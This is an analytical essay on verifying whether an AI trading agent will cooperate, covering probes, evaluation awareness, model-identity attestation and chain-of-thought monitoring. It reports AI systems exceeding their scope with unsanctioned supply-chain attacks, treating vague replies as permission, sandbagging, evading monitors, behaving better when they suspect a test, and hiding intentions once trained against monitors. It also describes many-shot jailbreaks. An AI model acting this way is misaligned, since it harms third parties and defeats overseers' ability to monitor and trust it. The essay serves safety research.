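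One of the more promising tools lets investigators ask questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to train a language model to answer these questions, and its tests include having the trained model recover secret words from other models trained to hide them. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that a model trained to read activations can develop blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal.

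### What full access adds

Optimists can point out that Birch would have much more evidence than Frank's readers did. A stranger's face shows a little of what the person feels, and an observer gets only one look. Anyone who holds a model's weights can record all of its activations, run it through a thousand mock deals with different partners, and rerun a deal from the same point with a single detail changed. Across 31 models, the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested also did better on more capable models when those models were instructed to lie.

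The ability to alter activations may be the greatest advantage, because it lets Birch test for what Koliofotis called a red beard, a sign that shares its cause with the conduct. If changing what the probe reads also changes what the model does, the sign is causally connected to the conduct. Mohsin and Rahman tried this by erasing the instruction probe's direction while the agents were colluding. Collusion then succeeded 26 per cent of the time instead of 41, and erasing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the direction to agents that refused to collude didn't make them collude, so the probe was reading only part of what produces collusion.

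Sceptics reply that the labels come from staged cases. Researchers tell or train a model to lie because they have no confirmed examples of a capable model lying to protect its own aims. Such examples are hard to collect because labelling them correctly requires knowing what the model believed, which is what the lie detector was meant to measure.

Running more tests doesn't solve this, because repetition only averages out random errors. A probe that misses a trained lie because it wasn't trained to detect that kind of lie will miss it every time. Birch also learns little from a thousand mock deals if the model detects that it is probably being tested and behaves differently.

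Cooney and colleagues think a weak hope for lie detectors is plausible, namely that they give auditors some useful evidence alongside other tools. They think the strong hope, that lie detectors can support claims such as "this model does not have that goal" with at least 95 per cent confidence, is well out of reach.

Gauthier's standard for translucency requires only that readings be better than chance. By that standard, some models' lies and intentions are already translucent to a reader with full access, at least in staged tests. The sceptics currently have the stronger case about the disposition Birch cares about, because none of these studies measured how often a reader accepts reliable cooperators and how often it accepts mimics. To measure both rates, researchers could use several training methods to produce conditional cooperators, reciprocal cooperators and defectors. They could then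 build a reader using the models from all but one method and test it on the models from the method left out.

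## When a model's behaviour changes with the context

Birch's engineers would study Alder's model in mock deals and then rely on it in a real one. Their reading is useful only if the same disposition produces the order at one o'clock. A different instruction, a longer conversation or a suspicion that the deal is a test might lead the same model to hold back.

### Masks and finks

The simplest philosophical account treats a disposition as a conditional. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and Alder's agent is reliable if it would ship when it met a partner that ships.

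Philosophers have found counterexamples. Mark Johnston described a fragile glass that would survive a fall because it is stuffed with packing material, which masks its fragility. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current the moment anything touches the wire. Philosophers call such a case a fink, because the event that should trigger the disposition removes it.

If Alder's agent would normally cheat but ships whenever it suspects a test, the suspicion masks its disposition to cheat. If it follows MacIntosh's reasoning and goes back to straightforward maximization once its partner has committed, its disposition to ship is finkish.

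David Lewis proposed a repair in the 1990s. Roughly, an object has a disposition if some internal property would produce the response for as long as the object kept it. In a language model, the obvious candidate for that property is the weights, which normally stay the same throughout a deal. Unless someone swaps or alters the model, only its input can change, so Birch mainly has to worry about masks.

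We could say that a fragile glass breaks when struck "under normal conditions", because everyone knows roughly what those are for a glass, but nobody has settled what they are for a purchasing agent. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested looking instead at the proportion of relevant situations in which the object would respond. On their account, Alder's agent is reliable if it would ship in enough of the situations where it meets a reliable partner. This makes reliability a rate, and the rate means little until we specify which situations count.

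### The same doubt about people

Some philosophers doubt that people have the broad character traits we ascribe to them. This view, situationism, draws on experiments. In one, published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10 per cent of those in a great hurry did. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had found that children's honesty in one situation, such as a classroom test, only weakly predicted their honesty in another.

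Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such findings to argue against the existence of traits like honesty and compassion as people usually understand them. Doris allowed that people may have narrower traits, such as honesty in a particular kind of test. Critics reply that a person's average behaviour over many occasions is much more stable than single acts. This stability helps an employer who will see someone's work for years, but Birch has only one deal with Alder.

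Darley and Batson compared groups of students because they could not send one student past the same man twice under different conditions. Researchers can put one language model in the same situation repeatedly and vary the context to measure how much it affects that particular agent's behaviour.

### Cooperation that depends on wording

Experimenters already try to keep familiar words from influencing models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a repeated game in which the moves are called "blue" and "yellow" and the prompt never names the prisoner's dilemma.

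Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the larger models they tested cooperated much less when the moves were called "Circle" and "Square". They also had Llama-3-70B reason step by step before answering, and it went from cooperating with copies of itself to almost always defecting. On six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 per cent of rounds.

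Replacing the payoffs with equivalent ones made little difference to those three models as long as the moves were still called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Other models are more sensitive. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, substantially altered how often five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The size of the effect varied across the five prompt languages tested. An agent's reliability could therefore depend on whether Alder states prices in euros or cents.

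A model's behaviour can also depend on how its partner is described. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, was highly sensitive to framings such as a diplomatic relationship or a casual friendship.

The length of the relationship can also change a model's behaviour. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, where everyone gains if everyone bids less. Agents told to consider only the current round ended up at the Nash equilibrium. Agents cooperated when told that there would be ten rounds and that lower bids would help everybody. When the prompt did not mention the number of rounds, play was unstable. In the paper's model of their reasoning, agents give less weight to others' payoffs as the last round approaches,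 so someone who watched only the early rounds would expect too much cooperation in a one-shot deal.

Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model may also comply with a request it would normally refuse if a long prompt contains hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant fulfils harmful requests. The effect grew with the number of examples. Training can reduce this kind of weakness. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resists such manipulation better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

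Not every change of wording has a large effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a public goods game retold as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5 per cent of its tokens under the technical description and 94.0 per cent under the story. The reasoning model o1-mini gave moderately more under the story, but still tended to defect. The story version was run only once, so this is weak evidence that some differences between models persist when the wording changes.

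### A rate under stated conditions

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured a disposition as a rate. Working at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), they gave OpenAI's models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, and the public internet was not among them. They counted supply-chain attacks, in which a model tries to plant malicious code in outside software that its target uses.

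Other language models simulated all the systems, so the attacks harmed nobody. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Under these conditions, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, though it faced fewer scenarios.

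A language model wrote the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to elicit the behaviour, so these figures don't measure the chance that each model will attack someone during ordinary work. OpenAI's normal safeguards would also probably have blocked much of the behaviour. But some runs reached their limit before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

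Adding one sentence to the instructions made Astra much less likely to act against forbidden targets. In ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, it acted against forbidden targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. The added sentence reduced the odds of misbehaviour about twelvefold, while the odds of an attack in the main test were about six times higher for Astra than for Sol. The sentence therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between the two models, though the comparison is rough because the two results come from different scenarios and count slightly different actions.

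In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44 per cent of runs. A firm "no" might have changed that rate. If Alder's agent asks its owner before keeping a partner's goods, Birch also needs to know how Alder would answer.

### When the model suspects a test

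Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that its rate had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly. It can therefore make a model look more reliable in tests than it would be in a real deal.

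A model might also behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it may see no harm in attacking them. Souly and colleagues believe this may explain some of Astra's attacks, and regard it as the main limitation of their results. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had also taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge. The Astra system card notes earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their scope. Alder's agent might make the same mistake and keep both batches in a real deal because it thinks neither exists.

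OpenAI also measured evaluation awareness by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol at the second-highest level of severity, so openly expressed awareness does not explain Astra's advantage.

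Apollo's tests of Astra were harder to interpret. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of the 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm false labels would do. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because Astra showed this awareness so often and testing lasted only a few days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. These percentages come from different tests than the 2025 figures, so we can't treat the two sets as a single trend.

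All these measurements count only awareness that a model puts into words. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning more than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The absence of any mention of a test in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the model did not suspect one.

### Is there a stable disposition to read?

One response is that it may be a mistake to call a model a cooperator or a defector if new labels or a different language can switch it from one to the other. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* takes a similar position, concluding that measures of cooperation "should not be treated as fixed model traits". On this view, Birch learns only about the contexts it has seen, and the agent is effectively opaque in all others.

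The alternative is that the disposition is real but is a map from contexts to behaviour. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda defended a similar view of people. A child might reliably become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him, and that pattern can be stable even though his aggression varies. In a language model, the map gives the probability of each order for every possible input. Birch can then predict an order in a context it has never seen if it knows how these probabilities change from one context to the next.

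Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to estimate part of such a map. They varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, and counted acts that humans would disapprove of. In their statistical model, each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed factor. If two features each double the odds, a model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time without them should do so about 4 per cent of the time with both. Birch could then predict the effect of a combination it had never tested. The prediction fails if the features interact, for example if a threat matters only when the agent also has a goal to protect.

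Six of the features, such as a threat to replace the model, affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and direct instructions to avoid misbehaviour and to act independently or consult humans. The two groups predicted misbehaviour about equally well. The instructions were among the features with the largest effects, so the second group's predictive power did not come only from irrelevant details such as the date.

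The second view seems better. A model with fixed weights has some probability of shipping for any given input, even if nobody knows what it is. But if that probability varies erratically from one input to another, Birch is no better off than if the model had no disposition at all. How much the disposition helps Birch in practice depends on how well the model's behaviour in contexts Birch can see predicts its behaviour in contexts Birch can't see.

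### An example with two contexts

Suppose that Alder might have either of two agents. The table shows how often each ships to a partner that ships:

| | Agent thinks the deal is a test | Agent thinks the deal is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady agent** | 90% | 90% |
| **Switching agent** | 98% | 40% |

Both agents recognise real deals as real. When Birch ships in a real deal, it earns 1.8 on average from the steady agent but only 0.8 from the switching agent, less than the 1 it would get if it and the agent both held back. Yet if both agents recognise every mock deal as a test, the switching agent looks like the better partner.

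Suppose that the switching agent recognises only half of the mock deals. Birch sees it ship 69 per cent of the time, which still looks good enough. Birch could discard every run in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test. If the agent always mentioned its suspicions, it would ship in 40 per cent of the remaining runs, which is its true rate. But if it mentions them only half the time, Birch discards 25 runs in 100 and keeps another 25 in which the agent suspected a test without saying so. The agent ships in about 59 per cent of the remaining runs, so Birch still accepts it.

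If the first view is right, Birch should not apply any of these figures to real deals. If the second is right, Birch can try to work out what the switching agent responds to and estimate the missing column.

On either view, a more direct remedy is to make mock deals identical to real ones in everything the agent receives, because the same model with the same input has the same chance of shipping. OpenAI came fairly close with its replays of coding tasks. When another model had to pick the real record from each pair, it chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart.

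Alder, however, writes its own agent's instructions. In real deals, it could add a line that Birch never sees, telling the agent to keep the goods. Such an agent is a mimic, and testing it in the visible contexts will not expose it. Suppose Birch's reader accepts 90 per cent of reliable agents and 10 per cent of ordinary unreliable ones, a ratio of 9. If a quarter of the unreliable agents behave reliably in every visible context, the reader accepts 90 per cent of those too. Its false acceptance rate rises to 30 per cent and the ratio falls to 3, which is no longer enough for reliable agents to do better in an evenly split population.

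## Proving which model is running

Birch could test one agent thoroughly and then face a different one in the real deal. Suppose Birch's engineers run hundreds of mock deals with a model that Alder supplies, and conclude that it ships to partners that ship. Alder could then use a cheaper or less scrupulous model with a similar writing style in the real deal. Birch therefore needs to know both what the tested model is disposed to do and whether that model is the one running in the real deal.

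Most methods for checking a model's identity were developed because customers who pay for a particular model through a provider's interface cannot see whether the provider is running a smaller one.

### Comparing outputs

An auditor can check which model is running by comparing what the agent writes with what the claimed model writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. The auditor then compares replies in pairs and counts the positions where they have the same token.

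Suppose two reference replies match at 30 per cent of positions on average, two of the provider's replies match at 32 per cent, and a reference reply and a provider's reply match at 25 per cent. The distance between the two sources is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.12. If both sources ran the same model, the three percentages would be about equal and the distance close to 0. To allow for chance, Gao and colleagues calculated the distance 1,000 times with both samples drawn from the reference model. They flagged a provider if its distance was larger than 95 per cent of those 1,000 distances.

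This rule gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of catching alterations such as compressing the model to save memory. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them produced different output from Meta's published weights. The output of one company's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A deviation is not necessarily fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers, warns that the test covers only the samples the auditor collected,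 so passing it does not prove that a provider is honest.

Birch could run this test without Alder's help if it kept a copy of the tested model or enough of that model's replies. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, found no other check on model identity that a customer could run alone.

### Providers that expect an audit

A provider that expects an audit can prepare for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways a provider could cheat. Classifiers trained to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the provider used the compressed model for only a fifth of its replies, Gao and colleagues' test flagged it about as rarely as it wrongly flagged an honest provider. Asking the model its name didn't help either, because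 a provider can write a false name into the model's instructions.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for such partial substitution. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all their replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still look out of place.

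With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When one reply in ten came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, and in one of these the test almost never detected it. An older release could still have quite different dispositions from the claimed model.

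Alder could cheat in far fewer than one reply in ten by answering every audit question with the genuine model and using the substitute only for the order to the warehouse. Birch's finding would then be accurate for 200 unimportant messages but wouldn't show which model wrote the order. Birch needs evidence tied to the order itself.

### Signed reports from secure hardware

Attestation is technical proof that a stated program or set of weights is running. It relies on processors that can seal off part of their memory, called an enclave, from the machine's owner. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the basic procedure:

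1. When a program loads into the enclave, the hardware calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. The program runs and produces an output.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the program's hash and a hash of the input and output.
4. The other party checks the signature against the hardware company's published key, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

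Birch can also send a fresh random number for the report to include, so that Alder can't reuse an old report.

Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a model by running Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. When 64 requests arrived at once, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by about 3 per cent and increased the wait for the first token by 16 per cent. With one request at a time, it reduced tokens per second by 15 per cent and increased the wait by 9 per cent.

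*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended attestation to a model's history. One signed report can show that a company produced a model by fine-tuning a known model on known data, and another can show that the resulting model wrote a given reply. The measurements added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations.

The design does not aim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware, or attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. This matters if Alder's machine is in Alder's own building. Birch would be safer if a cloud company that neither side controls ran the machine, but Birch would then have to trust that company as well as the chip's maker.

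### Proofs of the computation

Cryptographic proofs can verify which model is running without relying on trusted hardware, but they take much more computation. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it then produces a proof that running those weights on the request gives that reply. *From Models to Services* reports that one system, zkLLM, needs up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites an earlier system whose proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the prompt.

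Many of these proofs cover a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the rounded arithmetic that real servers use is difficult to prove exactly. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends proofs of randomly chosen layers to models with 70 billion parameters. But such a proof shows only that a reply agrees with a registered reference version, not that the provider's ordinary server ever ran the model.

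Song's system is meant to cover the ordinary server's arithmetic by checking random pieces of it against set limits for rounding error. If half of the pieces are wrong, ten random checks will miss all of the errors less than one time in a thousand. The system makes 315 checks by default because a dishonest server could keep retrying until the checks missed its errors. A proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

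By default, the system may accept a reply when just under half of the computation or just under half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering this tolerance to 10 per cent takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the work. Song argues that the default suits realistic cheating, since a provider that substitutes a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong. But Alder would need to change only one word, from "ship" to "hold". Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee, so the proof, which was designed to protect a customer's money, is a poor fit for a partner who depends on a single order.

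Random audits take less computation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and stores about a kilobyte of data for each token, so that a customer can later demand a check. The possibility of a check can deter a company that wants to keep its customers. But in a one-shot deal, Birch would learn about the substitution only after losing its connectors.

### A certified model with a hidden instruction

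Even if all of this works and Birch knows for certain which weights are running, Alder can still add the hidden line described earlier, telling the agent to keep the goods, and Alder's certificate will still be genuine. Suppose the agent shipped to reliable partners 95 per cent of the time in Birch's tests but ships only 5 per cent of the time with that line. Birch then earns 0.10 on average by shipping, instead of the 1.90 its tests led it to expect, and Alder earns 2.95.

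Certifying the weights could still help if most companies that cheat did so by swapping models. Suppose half of all companies deploy reliable agents, and Birch's tests accept 90 per cent of reliable agents and 10 per cent of unreliable ones. Among the unreliable companies, 40 per cent show Birch a reliable agent and then swap the model, 20 per cent show a reliable agent and then add an instruction, and 40 per cent deploy the agent they showed.

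| | False acceptance rate | Ratio of acceptance to false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 58% | 1.6 |
| Certified weights | 22% | 4.1 |
| Certified weights, and the swappers add an instruction instead | 58% | 1.6 |

In a population like this, reliable agents do better only if the ratio exceeds 3. Certifying the weights achieves that only until operators who swap models learn to change a model's behavior by adding a sentence to its prompt, which is easier than swapping the model.

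Weights leave out more than an agent's instructions. Alder could load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the certified model behaves. It could give the agent a memory file of notes about partners who were easy to cheat. Or it could leave the agent unchanged but disconnect its "ship" command from the warehouse, so that an honest agent gives an order that nobody carries out. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that others must verify an agent's tools, permissions and restrictions as well as its hardware.

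For a short program, by contrast, knowing which program is running can be enough, because Birch can read the code to see what it will do. When two models delegate their deal to a few lines of code, attestation supplies the missing evidence that the code Birch read is the code that is running. Tennenholtz's program could compare attested hashes instead of files.

Jin and colleagues also use attestation. They certify that a public filter, called a guardrail, checks everything a private agent does, while the agent's instructions stay secret. Attestation made responses about 34 per cent slower on average, and verification exposed every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the report or the response. But one of the filters, a language model, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. Developers can also study the filter to find ways to fool it, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the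 certificate as proof of safety.

### What a combined certificate would contain

Birch's test results apply to the deal only if Birch tested the whole system that will give the order. To guarantee this, a certificate would have to cover the system's weights, instructions, tools and memory, and attach the test results to that exact combination.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest existing design. The developer loads an encrypted model into an enclave, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a report linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the first report, then signs a second report linking the model, the user's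 prompt, the reply and the score.

Their prototype ran on ordinary processors rather than graphics processors, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an unprotected graphics processor. They expect that suitable graphics hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to test a compressed model because memory was limited. Their design allows a developer to deploy the full model based on a compressed version's score, which is risky if compression changes the disposition Birch cares about.

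Other projects cover more of the system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a signed report that includes the agent's code, model, adapters, policy, inputs and results. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with approved versions before an agent runs. It does this only in a simulation and without signed reports. Song's commitment includes hidden instructions, but the proofs don't establish that a tool's output is true.

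| What the certificate must show | What exists today |
|---|---|
| The weights and adapters are the ones Birch tested | Attestation on commercial hardware |
| The instructions are the same | Song's commitment, and a simulated check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* |
| The tools and memory are the same | Partial coverage in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, and signed conversation histories from Chantasantitam and colleagues |
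| The test results belong to this system | Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, for general knowledge, summaries and toxic language |
| The test separates reliable partners from unreliable ones at known error rates | No established test |
| The warehouse obeys only the certified agent | Alder and Birch would have to arrange this themselves |

The parts that identify a system are much more developed than the test of its disposition. Exact identification also fails after any small change, as Tennenholtz's comparison of files does. If Alder corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions, the hash changes and Birch has to repeat its tests, so a practical certificate needs tests that use little enough compute to run after every update.

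Alder has a legitimate reason to hide some instructions, such as the highest price it will pay. A hash lets it keep them secret while Birch tests the complete system. But suppose the hidden instructions tell the agent to keep the goods only when a batch is worth more than a certain sum, and Birch tests only smaller batches. Birch would then lose its connectors in a larger deal, even though the same system ran in both the test and the deal and every signature was valid.

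Alder could avoid this suspicion by publishing the instructions on how to treat partners and sealing only its prices. Alternatively, the audit code inside the enclave could read the sealed text and report whether it contains an instruction to cheat. If a language model read the text, Birch would need to know how often it misses such an instruction and how often it reports one that isn't there.

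## Paying a cost to be readable

A certificate covering everything that matters would be expensive for Alder to produce, and it could reveal things Alder would rather keep private. But if an unreliable company would find the certificate too expensive to be worth getting, then Alder's having one gives Birch some evidence that Alder is reliable.

### Signals that cheats can't afford

The economist Michael Spence worked out this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which shows how schooling could reveal ability even if it taught nothing useful. Suppose able workers produce 2 and other workers produce 1, but employers can't tell which is which. A year of schooling costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. Employers pay 2 to people with at least a year and a half of schooling, and 1 to everyone else. After subtracting the cost of a year and a half of schooling, an able worker ends up with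 1.25 and any other worker with 0.5. Either would get 1 without schooling, so only able workers study. Any requirement between one and two years has the same effect.

Both kinds of worker gain 1 from passing as able, so schooling separates them only if it costs the less able more. In Alder and Birch's swap, unreliable agents also have more to gain. If Birch ships only to agents it thinks are reliable, its trust raises a reliable agent's payoff from 1 to 2 and an unreliable agent's from 1 to 3. A signal therefore separates them only if

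cost to a reliable agent < 1 and cost to an unreliable agent > 2.

Suppose that Birch deals only with companies that open their systems to inspectors for four days. Each day costs an honest company 0.2 in staff time and a dishonest company 0.6, because the dishonest company must also build a clean system to show the inspectors. After the four days, the honest company would end up with 1.2 and the dishonest one with 0.6. Either would get 1 by refusing, so only the honest company lets the inspectors in.

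If better software cut the dishonest company's cost to 0.4 a day, no length of inspection would work. It would take more than five days to deter dishonest companies, and by then honest companies would refuse inspection too. For inspection to work, each day has to cost a dishonest company more than twice as much as it costs an honest one. This factor of 2 is the same as the temptation term in Gauthier's inequality.

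A message about guilt is equally hard for both kinds of agent to send, so it doesn't distinguish them. Frank's involuntary signals don't need to be harder for one kind to send, because people can't choose whether to blush.

### When silence counts against you

Some claims are easy both to make and to check. Suppose that four companies have agents that ship to reliable partners 95, 75, 55 and 35 per cent of the time. Each company can prove its agent's true rate for free, and partners offer better terms to agents they expect to be more reliable. If no company publishes its rate, partners assume the average of 65 per cent, so the two best companies do better by publishing. Partners then expect only 45 per cent from a company that stays silent, so the third company publishes too, and partners can infer that the last company's rate is 35 per cent.

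Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the result to work by Milgrom and Grossman in 1981, and cites later work on when it fails. One reason it can fail is that disclosure is costly. If publishing costs a company as much as a 12-percentage-point rise in its apparent reliability is worth, the third company stays silent, because publishing would raise its apparent rate by only 10 points.

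Partners may also be unsure whether a silent company could have proved anything. If half the companies at each level have no way to prove their rate, the third and fourth companies can hide among them. Partners then expect about 58 per cent from a silent company, which is more than the third or fourth would get by publishing.

The argument also works only if companies gain from seeming a little more reliable. Alder and Birch's swap has fixed terms, and Birch's agent ships whenever it expects Alder to ship more than half the time. When companies ship 65 per cent of the time on average, Birch's agent would ship to a company that publishes nothing, so even the most reliable company has no reason to publish.

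For language models, the uncertainty about which companies could prove their models reliable matters most. Without an established test of reliability, a company may be silent because it has nothing to publish. Birch will be able to infer more from a company's silence once good tests are common.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If Alder's agent wrote "agree to the swap, then keep the cable", a monitor could raise the alarm before the agent gave its order. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They noted that it misses some misbehaviour, and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how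 reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

A chain of thought is good evidence only if the model can't easily shape it for its readers. In March 2026, most models seemed unable to. OpenAI and several universities told 13 models to alter their reasoning while solving problems, for example by avoiding certain words. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the models succeeded in between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of cases. Written reasoning was at the time closer to an involuntary signal, like Frank's blush, than to one chosen for its effect on others, like Spence's schooling.

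GPT-6 Astra weakened this reassurance in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It also stressed that the evidence came largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade the monitors.

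Keeping reasoning readable can mean giving up a more efficient design. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

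Reading the reasoning costs money too. OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer that pays for this while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, so developers face a prisoner's dilemma too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) states that the company's pause in training that September had "a real competitive cost". It proposes shared capability thresholds for all developers, with monitorability as the main condition for passing the first.

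### Training against the reader

Developers could try to make a model safer by penalising it whenever a monitor finds a bad intention in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the intention or by no longer writing it down, and the training rewards both equally.

Suppose Alder has 100 versions of its agent, half of them reliable. A reader flags 80 per cent of the unreliable versions and 10 per cent of the reliable ones. If Alder throws away every flagged version, it keeps 45 reliable and 10 unreliable, so 82 per cent of those left are reliable.

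Suppose Alder instead retrains each flagged version until the reader passes it. Of the 40 flagged unreliable versions, half become reliable and half stop showing the sign but stay unreliable. Alder ends up with 70 reliable versions and 30 unreliable ones, and the reader accepts them all. The agents have improved on average, but the ratio of the acceptance rate to the false acceptance rate has fallen from 4.5 to 1, so Birch can no longer use the reader's result to judge whether a version is reliable.

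How many versions learn to hide depends on whether the sign or the conduct is easier to change. If both had a single cause, as in Koliofotis's red-beard explanation, training away the sign would also train away the conduct. This isn't guaranteed with a chain of thought, because a model can leave out a sentence and still do what it described. Developers run the same risk if they use a probe's score as a training target.

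One precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the graders, the models that score another model's work during reinforcement learning. The graders then reward or penalise what the model did, and put no direct pressure on how it described its plans. This also has a drawback, since the developer loses a convenient way to correct bad reasoning.

The precaution can fail by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had scored chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that monitorability had not suffered. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning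 run. That documentation would be a good place to record what the graders saw.

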